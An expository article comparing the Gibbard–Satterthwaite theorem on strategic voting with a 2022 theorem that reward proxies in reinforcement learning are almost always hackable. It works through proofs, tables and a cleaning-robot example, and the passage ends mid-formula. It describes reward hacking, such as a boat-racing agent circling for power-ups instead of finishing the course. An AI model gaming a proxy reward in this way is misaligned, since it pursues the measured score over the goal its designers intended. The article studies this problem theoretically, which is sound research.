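# The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the rarity of unhackable reward proxies

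## Voting rules, reward functions and what it means to game them

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. It concerns votes that pick a single winner from three or more candidates. Under nearly every method of counting such votes, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by casting a dishonest ballot. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s.

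A theorem about reinforcement learning sounds much like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want as a number, so they train the program on a stand-in. Sometimes the program then increases its score on the stand-in while doing badly at the real task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one boat-racing game, for example, the program spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the course. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that stand-ins that can never mislead in this way are very rare.

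The two theorems may express a single fact about imperfect measures, stated once for elections and once for machines, or they may be separate facts that happen to sound alike. Both may also set a standard so high that falling short of it matters little in practice. Very little published work compares them, so most of the case for each view has to come from the theorems themselves, which depend heavily on their definitions.

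### Ballots and voting rules

Suppose a group must choose one of several alternatives, such as candidates for an office or sites for a school. Each voter's ballot ranks the alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A voting rule, which economists call a social choice function, assigns one winner to every possible set of ballots, so it must include a way to break ties. With three alternatives, there are six possible rankings, so four voters can submit 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 different sets of ballots. A voting rule for them is equivalent to a list of 1,296 winners, one for each set of ballots.

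The Borda count, a familiar voting rule, gives each of three alternatives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. The highest total wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Suppose the first two of four voters rank A first, B second and C third, while the last two rank B first, A second and C third. The table compares honest voting with what happens when the fourth voter lies.

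| | All four honest | Fourth voter dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| First and second voters | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Third voter | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Fourth voter | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| Scores | A 6, B 6, C 0 | A 5, B 6, C 1 |
| Winner | A, on the tie-break | B |

The fourth voter prefers B to A and gets B elected by misreporting her preferences. Her honest and dishonest ballots both rank B first, but the dishonest one ranks A below the candidate everyone likes least.

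Under the general definition in Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), a voter manipulates a voting system if, by misrepresenting his preferences, he secures a result he prefers to the one his honest ballot would have produced. The word need not imply blame. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses it as a technical term for strategic misreporting, then gives separate reasons why the practice can be undesirable.

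A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A single profitable lie, open to one voter at one of the 1,296 sets of ballots, disqualifies a rule, and the table contains such a lie for the Borda count. The lie counts even if it could fail against other ballots. If an A supporter responds by reporting A, C, B, the scores become A 5, B 5, C 2, and A wins again on the tie-break. If all four voters bury their rival in this way, all three alternatives tie at 4 points and C loses only on the alphabetical tie-break. Under a strategy-proof rule, voters don't have to guess how others will vote, because an honest ballot is always at least as good for them as any other.

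Some rules do pass, such as a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed voter's favourite among the possible winners. The dictator gets her favourite by naming it, and the other voters cannot change the result, so nobody has a reason to lie. Tipping the balance in one election, as the fourth voter did above, does not make a voter a dictator. The Borda count has no dictator, because in the table A wins in the first column although the third and fourth voters put B on top, and B wins in the second column although the first and second voters put A on top.

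The last term is the preference domain, the set of preferences voters are assumed to be able to hold. An unrestricted domain includes all six rankings, but in some settings voters would not hold all of them. Suppose the alternatives are a low, a middle and a high tax rate, and every voter likes a rate less the further it is from her ideal. Then nobody ranks the middle rate last, so only four of the six rankings remain. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, and narrower domains give voters fewer opportunities to gain by misreporting their preferences.

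### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning breaks a task into states and actions. A state is a situation the agent (the program that learns) can be in, and an action is something it can do there. Each action leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s.

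The agent acts many times over, and later rewards usually count for less: a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. The expected return of a policy, written J(π) for a policy π, is the average total of discounted reward that the policy collects. There is a convenient way to compute it. Let the visit count F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Then

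J(π) = the sum, over all states s and actions a, of R(s, a) × F(s, a).

A simple example has one state, two actions with rewards of 3 and 1, and a discount factor of ½. A policy that always takes the first action has a discounted visit count of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 for that action and 0 for the other, so its expected return is 2 × 3 = 6. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step has an expected visit count of 1 for each action and an expected return of 3 + 1 = 4. The policy determines the visit counts and the reward function only weights them, so expected return is linear in the visit counts. The proof of the hacking theorem relies on this linearity.

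The true reward function expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward function is the one used to train the agent. Skalse and colleagues call the two hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. This means there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the true and proxy rewards. If no such pair exists, the two functions are unhackable. Two policies can tie under one function and differ under the other without making the functions hackable.

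The definition does not depend on how training proceeds, so it does not assume that the agent finds the best policy for the proxy, or even a good one. Skalse and colleagues chose it because how training will go is hard to predict, and a guarantee should hold whichever policies the agent passes through during training. They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

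Two kinds of proxy are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward function gives the same expected return to every policy in the policy set (the policies being compared), so it never ranks one above another and cannot reverse the true reward's ranking. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the set identically, as happens when one is double the other. Designers would like a proxy between these extremes, one that leaves out part of the true reward and still ranks some policies above others, but never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two. Whether such a proxy exists depends on the policy set.

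### A robot with three rooms to clean

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its policy set consists of the eight all-or-nothing plans, which either certainly clean each room or certainly leave it alone. The true reward is [1, 1, 1], which gives one point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. One proxy, [1, 1, 0], leaves out the kitchen. Another, [1, 0, 0], counts only the attic.

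| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable on these plans. Whenever it ranks one plan above another, the lead is at least one point. The true reward differs only in giving one point for the kitchen, which can at most bring the lower-ranked plan level. The proxy is also neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the kitchen and the true reward does not.

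The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A robot that switches from the second plan to the first increases its proxy reward but leaves the house dirtier.

Treating the rooms as equally valuable gives similar results. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

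Skalse and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for such cases: omissions are harmless as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail that the proxy keeps. This rule can fail. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.8, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen, which is worth less than either of the other rooms. The proxy then ranks the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), while the true reward ranks it below them (1.5 against 1.8). In the paper's appendix, they warn that no simple rule is available and that one has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

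### From a conjecture in 1961 to a theorem about rewards

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson remarked, in an *Econometrica* paper on a different problem, that a voting procedure under which voters never gain by voting strategically seemed unlikely to exist. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, considers the remark a clear statement of the later theorem. Dummett told Fara and Salles, in *An Interview with Michael Dummett*, that he never tried to prove it because he believed the proof would be terribly difficult. Gibbard published a proof in 1973. Satterthwaite (1975), in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions*, gave another, which he had reached independently and, according to Gibbard, in quite a different way. Dummett learned of their proofs only while preparing a book on voting that came out in 1984, and then worked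 out his own. As far as Skalse and colleagues knew, reward hacking had no formal definition until they gave one in 2022, in a paper that also presents their theorem and cites neither Gibbard nor Satterthwaite.

### The two theorems

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: if at least three alternatives can win and voters may hold any ranking, every strategy-proof voting rule is a dictatorship.

The first condition is phrased differently across sources. Gibbard counts the possible outcomes, and Salles requires for simplicity that every alternative win for some set of ballots. Demuynck's lecture notes, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2025), require that an alternative win whenever all voters put it first. These versions differ little in substance, and all of them exclude rules that use chance. With four voters and three alternatives, as in the earlier example, a voting rule is a list of 1,296 winners.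 There are 3 to the power of 1,296 such rules, a number with 619 digits. Exactly four of these rules are strategy-proof and let each alternative win for some set of ballots, and they are the dictatorships, one for each voter.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any open set of policies, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they are equivalent.

A policy set is open if it includes some policy and every policy that differs from it only by sufficiently small changes in action probabilities. The set of all policies is an example. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version of the result, in which two reward functions on the set of all policies can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. This version omits the case where the two functions are equivalent. For example, a reward function and the same function multiplied by two are unhackable, even if neither is constant.

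The robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] does not contradict the theorem, because the eight all-or-nothing plans do not form an open set. Under each plan, the robot cleans each room with probability 0 or 1, so the set excludes nearby plans, such as one where it cleans the kitchen 99 times in 100. If the robot may also choose at random, the theorem applies and the proxy becomes hackable.

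## Why strategy-proof voting rules are almost all dictatorships

Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every strategy-proof voting rule is a dictatorship if the number of voters is finite, at least three alternatives can win, voters may submit any ranking without ties, and the rule does not use chance.

The theorem holds even when there are infinitely many alternatives. Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, gives a computer-checkable proof that sets no upper limit on their number.

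The proof below follows Reny's *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (2001), which takes its method of finding the dictator from John Geanakoplos. In each step, we change some ballots and work out which alternatives can then win, given that no voter can ever gain by lying. We assume for now that every alternative can win.

### Ballot changes that leave the winner in place

A voting rule is monotonic if a winner keeps winning whenever ballots change without any alternative overtaking it on any ballot. Suppose A wins and one voter ranks the alternatives B, A, C. If she changes her ballot to A, B, C or to A, C, B, nothing has overtaken A, so A must still win. If she changes it to B, C, A, then C has overtaken A, and monotonicity allows a different winner.

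Every strategy-proof rule is monotonic. Suppose one voter changes her ballot, nothing on it overtakes A, and yet the winner switches from A to B. A voter whose true ranking is the old ballot could get B by submitting the new one, so strategy-proofness requires the old ballot to rank A above B. Since nothing has overtaken A, the new ballot also ranks A above B. But then a voter whose true ranking is the new ballot could get A instead of B by submitting the old one. This contradicts strategy-proofness, so the winner cannot have switched. If several ballots change, the same argument applies to them one at a time.

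The Borda count is not monotonic in this sense. In the earlier example with four voters, B wins when the fourth voter lies and submits B, C, A. If she switches to her true ranking, B, A, C, nothing moves above B on her ballot, yet A becomes the winner.

The proof uses monotonicity mostly through a fact about swaps. Suppose a voter moves B from just below A to just above it and changes nothing else. Then either the winner stays the same or it changes from A to B. If the winner was not A, the swap ranks nothing new above it, so it still wins. If A was the winner and a third alternative C replaced it, then reversing the swap would rank nothing new above C, so C would also have won before the swap, which contradicts A having won.

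Monotonicity also implies unanimity, meaning that an alternative A that everybody ranks first must win. Since A can win, it wins for some set of ballots. Moving A to the top of each of these ballots puts nothing ahead of it, so A still wins, and it keeps winning however the voters reorder the alternatives below it.

Unanimity in turn prevents an alternative from winning if everybody ranks some other alternative above it. Suppose B won although everybody ranked C above B. Moving C to the top of every ballot would put nothing new ahead of B, so B would still win even though everybody now ranked C first, which violates unanimity.

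### Finding the dictator

Suppose every ballot ranks A first and B last, so A wins by unanimity. We go through the voters in order and raise B, one place at a time, to the top of each ballot. A keeps winning while B is still below it on the ballot we are changing. When B passes A, either A keeps winning or B takes over. B must win once it tops every ballot, so the winner switches from A to B at some voter's ballot. We call her the pivotal voter.

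The table starts with the ballots just before and just after the switch. It shows three alternatives, but any others can go next to C on every ballot.

| Row | Voters before her | Pivotal voter | Voters after her | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
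| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

In row 3, all voters except the pivotal one have moved A down. Nothing has overtaken B, so B still wins.

In row 4, the pivotal voter lifts A back above B. By the fact about swaps, the winner is now either A or still B. If it were still B, then B would also have to win in row 1, because changing the ballots from row 4 to row 1 puts nothing new ahead of B. But A wins in row 1, so A must win in row 4.

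In row 5, C moves above B on the ballots of the pivotal voter and the voters before her. C does not move above A on any ballot, so A still wins.

In row 6, the voters after her swap A and B, so the winner is A or B. Everybody now ranks C above B, which rules out B, so A wins again.

Every voter except the pivotal one now ranks A last, but A wins. If the voters change their ballots but she keeps A first, nothing moves from below A to above it on any ballot, so A still wins. She can therefore make A win by ranking it first, whatever the others do.

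The choice of A was arbitrary, so for each alternative there is a voter who can make it win by ranking it first. This must be the same voter for every alternative. If one voter could do this for A and another for B, then A and B would both have to win when the first voter ranked A first and the second ranked B first. A single voter can therefore make any alternative win, which makes her a dictator.

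The proof assumed that every alternative can win. If some alternatives never win, moving them to the bottom of every ballot puts nothing new ahead of the winner, so the winner stays the same. The proof then applies to the remaining alternatives if there are at least three.

### What survives when a condition goes

The proof needs a third alternative in row 6, where C keeps B from winning. With only two alternatives, majority rule is strategy-proof, because a voter who misreports can only help the alternative she likes less. A rule that takes a majority vote between two fixed alternatives and ignores the rest is also strategy-proof, even when voters rank more than two. Shah points out in lecture slides on voting that a rule that always elects the same alternative is strategy-proof too, though he calls it unsatisfactory for most purposes.

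The proof works only if voters can submit any ranking, because it puts each alternative in turn at the bottom of other people's ballots. It doesn't apply to the earlier tax example, where nobody ranks the middle rate last and choosing the median of the voters' favourite rates is strategy-proof.

The number of voters must be finite because the proof changes ballots one voter at a time and has to reach the last voter. With infinitely many voters, a rule could elect an alternative if all but finitely many voters rank it first, and elect A if there is no such alternative. No single ballot affects the result, so nobody can gain by lying. Every alternative can win, and there is no dictator.

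The ban on ties within a ballot is less important. According to Gibbard, the theorem holds whether or not voters may express indifference, but a dictator who is indifferent between several favourites is guaranteed only one of them. Other voters may then influence which one, as in the serial dictatorship Gibbard describes, where a "prime henchman" chooses among the dictator's favourites.

Most familiar voting rules are not strategy-proof. According to Shah's slides, the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda answered critics of the Borda count by saying, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

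### Counting the rules

With two voters and three alternatives, there are 36 sets of ballots and 3³⁶ voting rules, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Every alternative can win under all but about 206 billion of these rules, roughly one in 730,000. Of the rules under which every alternative can win, only two are strategy-proof, and they are the dictatorships of the two voters.

Demuynck's lecture notes give a proof by the economist Arunava Sen that shows why, with two voters and three candidates, only two strategy-proof rules respect unanimity. The voters share a first choice in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of ballots, and unanimity fixes the winner. In the other 24, the proof shows that the winner must be one of their two first choices, and that a voter who gets their first choice in one of these cases gets it in all of them. The rule's designer can therefore choose only which voter always prevails. To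 handle more voters, the proof treats two of them as sharing one ballot, which reduces the problem to one with fewer voters.

If we drop the requirement that every alternative can win, 15 more rules are strategy-proof, for a total of 17. Three of the 15 ignore the votes, each always electing a particular alternative. The other 12 choose between two fixed alternatives, with four rules for each of the three possible pairs. For the pair A and B, the first rule lets one voter decide, the second lets the other voter decide, the third elects A unless both voters prefer B, and the fourth elects B unless both prefer A.

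Adding a third voter increases the number of rules to about 10¹⁰³ and the number of dictatorships to three. Most of these rules are arbitrary lists of winners that nobody would propose. The count shows how restrictive strategy-proofness is, but not how often a sensible rule gives voters a reason to lie.

### Procedures that do not use rankings

Under some procedures, voters do not rank the alternatives. In approval voting, for example, each voter ticks as many alternatives as she likes, and the one with the most ticks wins. It is unclear what an honest ballot would be, because a voter who prefers A to B and B to C could tick only A, or both A and B, without misstating her preferences.

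Gibbard's 1973 paper avoids this difficulty by leaving honesty out of the definitions. It covers every procedure in which each person chooses an action from an available set and the combination of actions determines the outcome. Gibbard called this a game form. The actions could be ticks on a ballot, scores out of ten or moves in a negotiation.

Vlek's slides on the 1973 paper, *Allan Gibbard*, give the definitions used in place of honesty. An action is dominant for a person if, whatever the others do, no other action would get her an outcome she prefers. A game form is straightforward if everybody has a dominant action for every preference ordering they might have. A dictator is a person who has, for each possible outcome, an action that brings it about whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

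Approval voting has no dictator, so it cannot be straightforward. For example, suppose a voter ranks A first, B second and C third, and alphabetical order breaks ties.

| Ticks from the other voters | She ticks only A | She ticks A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A 5, B 6, C 0 | A wins on the tie-break | B wins |
| A 0, B 5, C 6 | C wins | B wins on the tie-break |

She has to leave B unticked to get A elected in the first case but tick B to keep C out in the second, so her best ballot depends on how the others vote.

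The theorem about game forms follows from the theorem about rankings. Given a straightforward game form, voters can submit rankings to a clerk, who then takes an action for each voter that is dominant under the submitted ranking. Lying to the clerk could only change which action he takes, and no action does better for the voter than a dominant one, so this procedure is a strategy-proof voting rule.

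Every outcome of the original game form can still occur under the clerk. If some actions lead to an outcome x, and everybody likes x best, then the outcome remains x as the clerk's choices replace those actions one by one. Each replacement is a dominant action, so it gives its voter an outcome at least as good as x, which can only be x itself. The new voting rule therefore has at least three possible winners, so one voter is its dictator.

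She is also a dictator in the original procedure. Suppose the clerk acts for her as if she likes x best, but the others choose actions that lead to a different outcome, y. If we replace the others' actions with the ones the clerk would take for people who like y best, the outcome stays at y, by the same reasoning as before. But she is the dictator in the voting rule, so the outcome must be x. The others therefore could not have brought about y.

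Gibbard went in the opposite direction, proving the theorem about game forms first and obtaining the result for rankings as a special case. He also relied on Arrow's theorem, an earlier result about combining voters' rankings into one group ranking. Arrow proved that with at least three alternatives, one voter's preferences always prevail if the group ranking follows any preference that all voters share and orders each pair using only the voters' rankings of that pair. Reny printed proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem side by side to show that they use essentially the same argument.

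### Rules that use chance

Many elections settle ties by lot, so the theorem as stated does not cover their rules. The Borda count can still be manipulated when a coin toss breaks ties. In the four-voter example, the honest ballots leave A and B tied at 6 points. A coin toss would give B an even chance of winning, but the fourth voter can make B certain to win by submitting B, C, A.

In his 1977 paper, Gibbard considers every rule that turns voters' rankings into probabilities of winning. If a voter ranks A first, B second and C third, her ranking does not show whether she would rather have B for certain or toss a coin between A and C. Gibbard therefore gives each voter a utility for every alternative, a number for how much she values it, and assumes she wants the highest expected (average) utility. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can increase her expected utility by misreporting her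 ranking, whatever the others report and whatever utilities fit her true ranking.

Gibbard gives three examples of strategy-proof rules and calls them all unattractive. The first draws a single ballot at random and elects its first choice. The second draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them, so a voter who reverses the two on her ballot can only help the one she likes less. The third tosses a coin to choose between these two methods.

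In the Borda example, two of the four honest ballots rank A first and two rank B first, so drawing a ballot gives A and B a chance of ½ each. Drawing a pair gives A a chance of ⅔ and B a chance of ⅓, because A beats C and wins the tie against B alphabetically, while B beats only C. Choosing between the two methods by coin toss gives A a chance of 7/12 and B a chance of 5/12. The fourth voter's lie changes none of these chances.

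Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule works as if it first picked one of several simpler rules at random, with fixed probabilities, and then applied that rule to the ballots. Each simpler rule is either what Gibbard calls a unilateral rule, which depends on only one voter's ballot, or a duple rule, which allows only two fixed alternatives to win.

Some mixtures of this form still reward lying. For example, a rule that always elects one voter's last choice depends only on her ballot, but she can get her first choice elected by reversing her ranking. The full theorem therefore also requires two things of each simpler rule. Moving an alternative up a ballot must never reduce its chance of winning, and rearranging only the alternatives within the top part of a ballot must not change their combined chance of winning.

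The proof measures how much probability moves when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on her ballot. As in the proof without chance, the swap can affect only those two alternatives. Suppose instead that it changed the combined chance of some group that was at the top of her ballot both before and after the swap. If she valued everything in that group at nearly 1 and everything else at nearly 0, she would gain by submitting whichever ballot gave the group the better chance, even if that ballot was dishonest.

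Gibbard then shows that the amount of probability that moves is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the voter's own ballot and one that depends only on how all the voters rank the two swapped alternatives against each other. Terms of the first kind combine into unilateral rules, and terms of the second kind combine into duple rules.

### Random dictatorship and its cost

Most of these mixtures fail a modest efficiency requirement, which is that an alternative must have no chance of winning if there is another that every voter ranks above it. When there are at least three alternatives, the only strategy-proof rules that meet this requirement are random dictatorships, a result Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. In a random dictatorship, each voter has a fixed probability of being selected, and the selected voter's first choice wins.

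The proof eliminates the duple rules first. Suppose the mixture sometimes applies a rule under which only A or B can win. If everybody ranks C above both, A or B still has some chance of winning, which violates the efficiency requirement.

Every remaining rule in the mixture depends on a single voter's ballot. Suppose one of these rules gave B some chance of winning even though its voter ranked A above B. The other voters' ballots don't affect this rule, so B would keep that chance even if they all ranked A above B too, which would violate efficiency. Each remaining rule must therefore elect its voter's first choice, so the mixture is a random dictatorship.

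If all voters have the same chance of selection, a random dictatorship amounts to drawing one ballot from a hat. Nobody has a reason to lie and no voter has more influence than another. *Lottery Voting* (2010), a blog post about Gibbard's paper, mentions a 1984 *Yale Law Journal* article on the idea by the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar, as well as several philosophical discussions of it.

Choosing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot has the drawback of ignoring compromises. Suppose 100 households, split equally between two villages, must choose a site for a school. Each household values a school in its own village at 1, one halfway between the villages at 0.9 and one in the other village at 0. Drawing a ballot gives each village an even chance, so every household has an expected utility of 0.5. The halfway site would give every household 0.9, but it has no chance of winning because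 nobody ranks it first.

If one household alone names the halfway site first, it moves one percentage point of probability from its own village to that site and loses 0.001 in expected utility. If all 100 households did so, each would gain 0.4. This is consistent with strategy-proofness, which only ensures that no voter can gain by lying alone.

The same problem affects every random dictatorship in which at least two voters could be selected. Gibbard supposes that one of these voters has one favourite, everyone else has another, and all of them prefer a compromise to the lottery between the two favourites. So if a rule must also never produce a lottery when everyone would prefer another lottery or a guaranteed outcome, only an ordinary dictatorship is strategy-proof.

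Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a voting rule that leaves little to chance and respects unanimity is either open to manipulation or dictatorial.

A similar limit applies to ballots on which voters give more than a ranking, such as scores showing how strongly they feel. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) extended his theorem to procedures with any finite set of actions. If every voter has a dominant action for any utilities she might have, then the procedure is again a mixture of unilateral and duple procedures, once each voter's actions are restricted to a set that includes a dominant action for each of those possible utilities.

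## Why proxy rewards can almost always be hacked when every policy is allowed

Letting a voting rule use chance adds a few strategy-proof rules, but letting a reinforcement learning agent act at random has the opposite effect, because it makes proxies hackable that would otherwise be safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that on an open policy set, two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent or hackable. Equivalent proxies are safe, but they have to include everything that affects a comparison between policies.

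The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and an agent that can reach every state. It assumes nothing else about where actions lead, so it covers both mazes and games of chance.

### The cleaning robot with random plans

The robot's proxy [1, 1, 0], which leaves out the kitchen, is safe on the eight all-or-nothing plans because any two plans with different proxy returns differ by at least one point. If the robot can instead clean each room with any probability from 0 to 1, its true return is the sum of the three probabilities, and its proxy return is the sum of the first two. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen plan to the attic plan therefore raises the proxy return by 0.5 and halves the true return. This is possible because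 the difference in proxy return can now be arbitrarily small, while the kitchen is still worth up to a full point.

Reversals also occur between plans that barely differ. Suppose the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5. If it cleans the attic and the bedroom one percentage point more often each and the kitchen four points less often, its proxy return rises by 0.02 and its true return falls by 0.02. A small enough change in the same proportions also causes a reversal from any other plan that cleans each of the three rooms with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

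A more accurate proxy is still hackable. Under [1, 1, 0.99], cleaning only the kitchen scores 0.99 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.995, scores 0.995 on both. The order is again reversed, but the loss in true return is only 0.005. Because this proxy undervalues one room by 0.01, an increase in proxy return can never lower true return by as much as 0.01. The theorem classifies both this proxy and [1, 1, 0] as hackable, although under [1, 1, 0] the loss can come close to 1.

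A proxy can be hackable even if it leaves nothing out and ranks every action correctly. Suppose an agent has one state and three actions, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy rewards of 2, 1.1 and 0. A policy that takes the first action 52% of the time and the third action 48% of the time earns an average of 1.04 per step on both rewards. Always taking the second action earns 1 on the true reward and 1.1 on the proxy, so the mixed policy is better on the true reward but worse on the proxy. Once the agent can act at random, a proxy must get the relative sizes of the gaps between actions right, as well as their order, to be unhackable.

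### A short proof for agents with a memory

The theorem has a short proof if the agent's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on the set of all such policies.

If the two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both. This holds for any policy that has the highest proxy return among those with the highest true return. A policy with an even higher proxy return would have a lower true return, which would make the two rewards hackable, so none exists. The same reasoning gives a policy that is worst under both rewards.

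Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin before it starts, then follows the best policy throughout if it lands heads and the worst policy throughout if it lands tails. As the chance of heads goes from 0 to 1, the true and proxy returns each rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy therefore has the same true return as the coin toss at exactly one chance of heads, α, and the same proxy return at exactly one, β.

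Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.6 for some policy. Tossing a coin with a 0.45 chance of heads then gives a higher true return than that policy but a lower proxy return, so the rewards are hackable. Whenever α and β differ, a coin with a chance of heads halfway between them produces a reversal like this. If the rewards are unhackable, α and β must therefore be equal for every policy. Each policy then lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards, which makes the rewards equivalent.

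Skalse and colleagues use a hallway to show how tossing a coin between two policies differs from mixing their action probabilities. An agent that tosses a coin once between "always go left" and "always go right" picks a direction and sticks to it, while an agent that mixes the action probabilities picks a direction again at every step. The first agent has to remember how the coin landed, but an ordinary policy depends only on the current state. They concluded that the argument, which relies on the coin toss, does not apply to ordinary policies, and gave a different proof.

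The gap can be closed for the set of all ordinary policies. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) proved in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same visit counts. In each state, the counterpart takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's visit counts there.

Suppose an agent can wait or leave, and leaving ends the task. With a discount factor of ½, a policy that waits once and then leaves has discounted visit counts of 1 for waiting and ½ for leaving. A memoryless policy that waits with probability ⅔ each time has the same counts, ⅔ + ²⁄₉ + ²⁄₂₇ + … = 1 for waiting and ½ for leaving. The two policies behave differently, since the second may wait many times or not at all, but they have the same expected return under every reward function.

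The coin toss therefore has a memoryless counterpart with the same returns, so the short proof covers the set of all ordinary policies. It does not cover every smaller open set, because the counterpart of a coin toss between policies in the set may lie outside it.

### The geometric proof

For smaller open sets, it helps to treat visit counts as coordinates, so that each policy is a point in space and each reward function is an arrow. Expected return increases in the direction of the arrow and stays constant at right angles to it. The robot's three cleaning probabilities can also serve as coordinates, and its plans then fill a cube. The true reward [1, 1, 1] points from the corner where the robot cleans nothing to the corner where it cleans everything, while the proxy [1, 1, 0] points along the floor of the cube.

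Visit counts cannot vary freely, because they always add up to 1/(1 − γ) and the actions taken in one state determine how often the agent arrives in others. With |S| states and |A| actions, the possible visit counts lie in a flat space with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, one for each action probability the agent can choose independently. Only the part of a reward arrow that lies within this space affects comparisons between policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) calls the angle between two such parts the projected angle, and shows that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when this angle is zero.

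Suppose the angle θ is not zero. Rescale the true arrow and the proxy arrow, within the flat space, so that both have length 1, and call them u and w. Then take a step in the direction w − u. The changes in return are

proxy: w · (w − u) = 1 − cos θ, which is positive;

true: u · (w − u) = cos θ − 1, which is negative.

On these scales, the true return falls by exactly as much as the proxy return rises. A shorter step in the same direction changes both returns proportionally less. For the robot, this direction means cleaning the attic and bedroom slightly more often and the kitchen much less often, similar to the adjustment by one and four percentage points.

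The step is useful only if some policy in the set has the resulting visit counts, which is why the set must be open. An open set includes policies that give every action a positive probability. Such a policy visits every state, so its visit counts determine it. The probability of an action in a state is the visit count for that action divided by the total for the state. Near such a policy, action probabilities and visit counts therefore correspond one to one and continuously, and both have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. By a topological theorem called invariance of domain, every sufficiently small change in the visit counts within the flat space then comes from some small change in the action probabilities. Because the set is open, it contains the policies that result from these small changes, including one with the visit counts reached by a short enough step.

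In Skalse and colleagues' geometric argument, each policy corresponds to a point, and two flat surfaces pass through it: one on which the true return is constant and one on which the proxy return is constant. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and in one of the wedges between them the proxy return is higher and the true return lower than at that point. The surfaces must therefore coincide to avoid a reversal. Because both returns are linear, agreement close to one policy then extends to the whole policy set, including any part outside the open region.

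### How rare safe proxies are

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So does adding a trivial reward function, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that trivial reward functions are the only ones that can be added to any reward function without changing the ranking.

Trivial reward functions need not be constant. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a next state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

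γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …,

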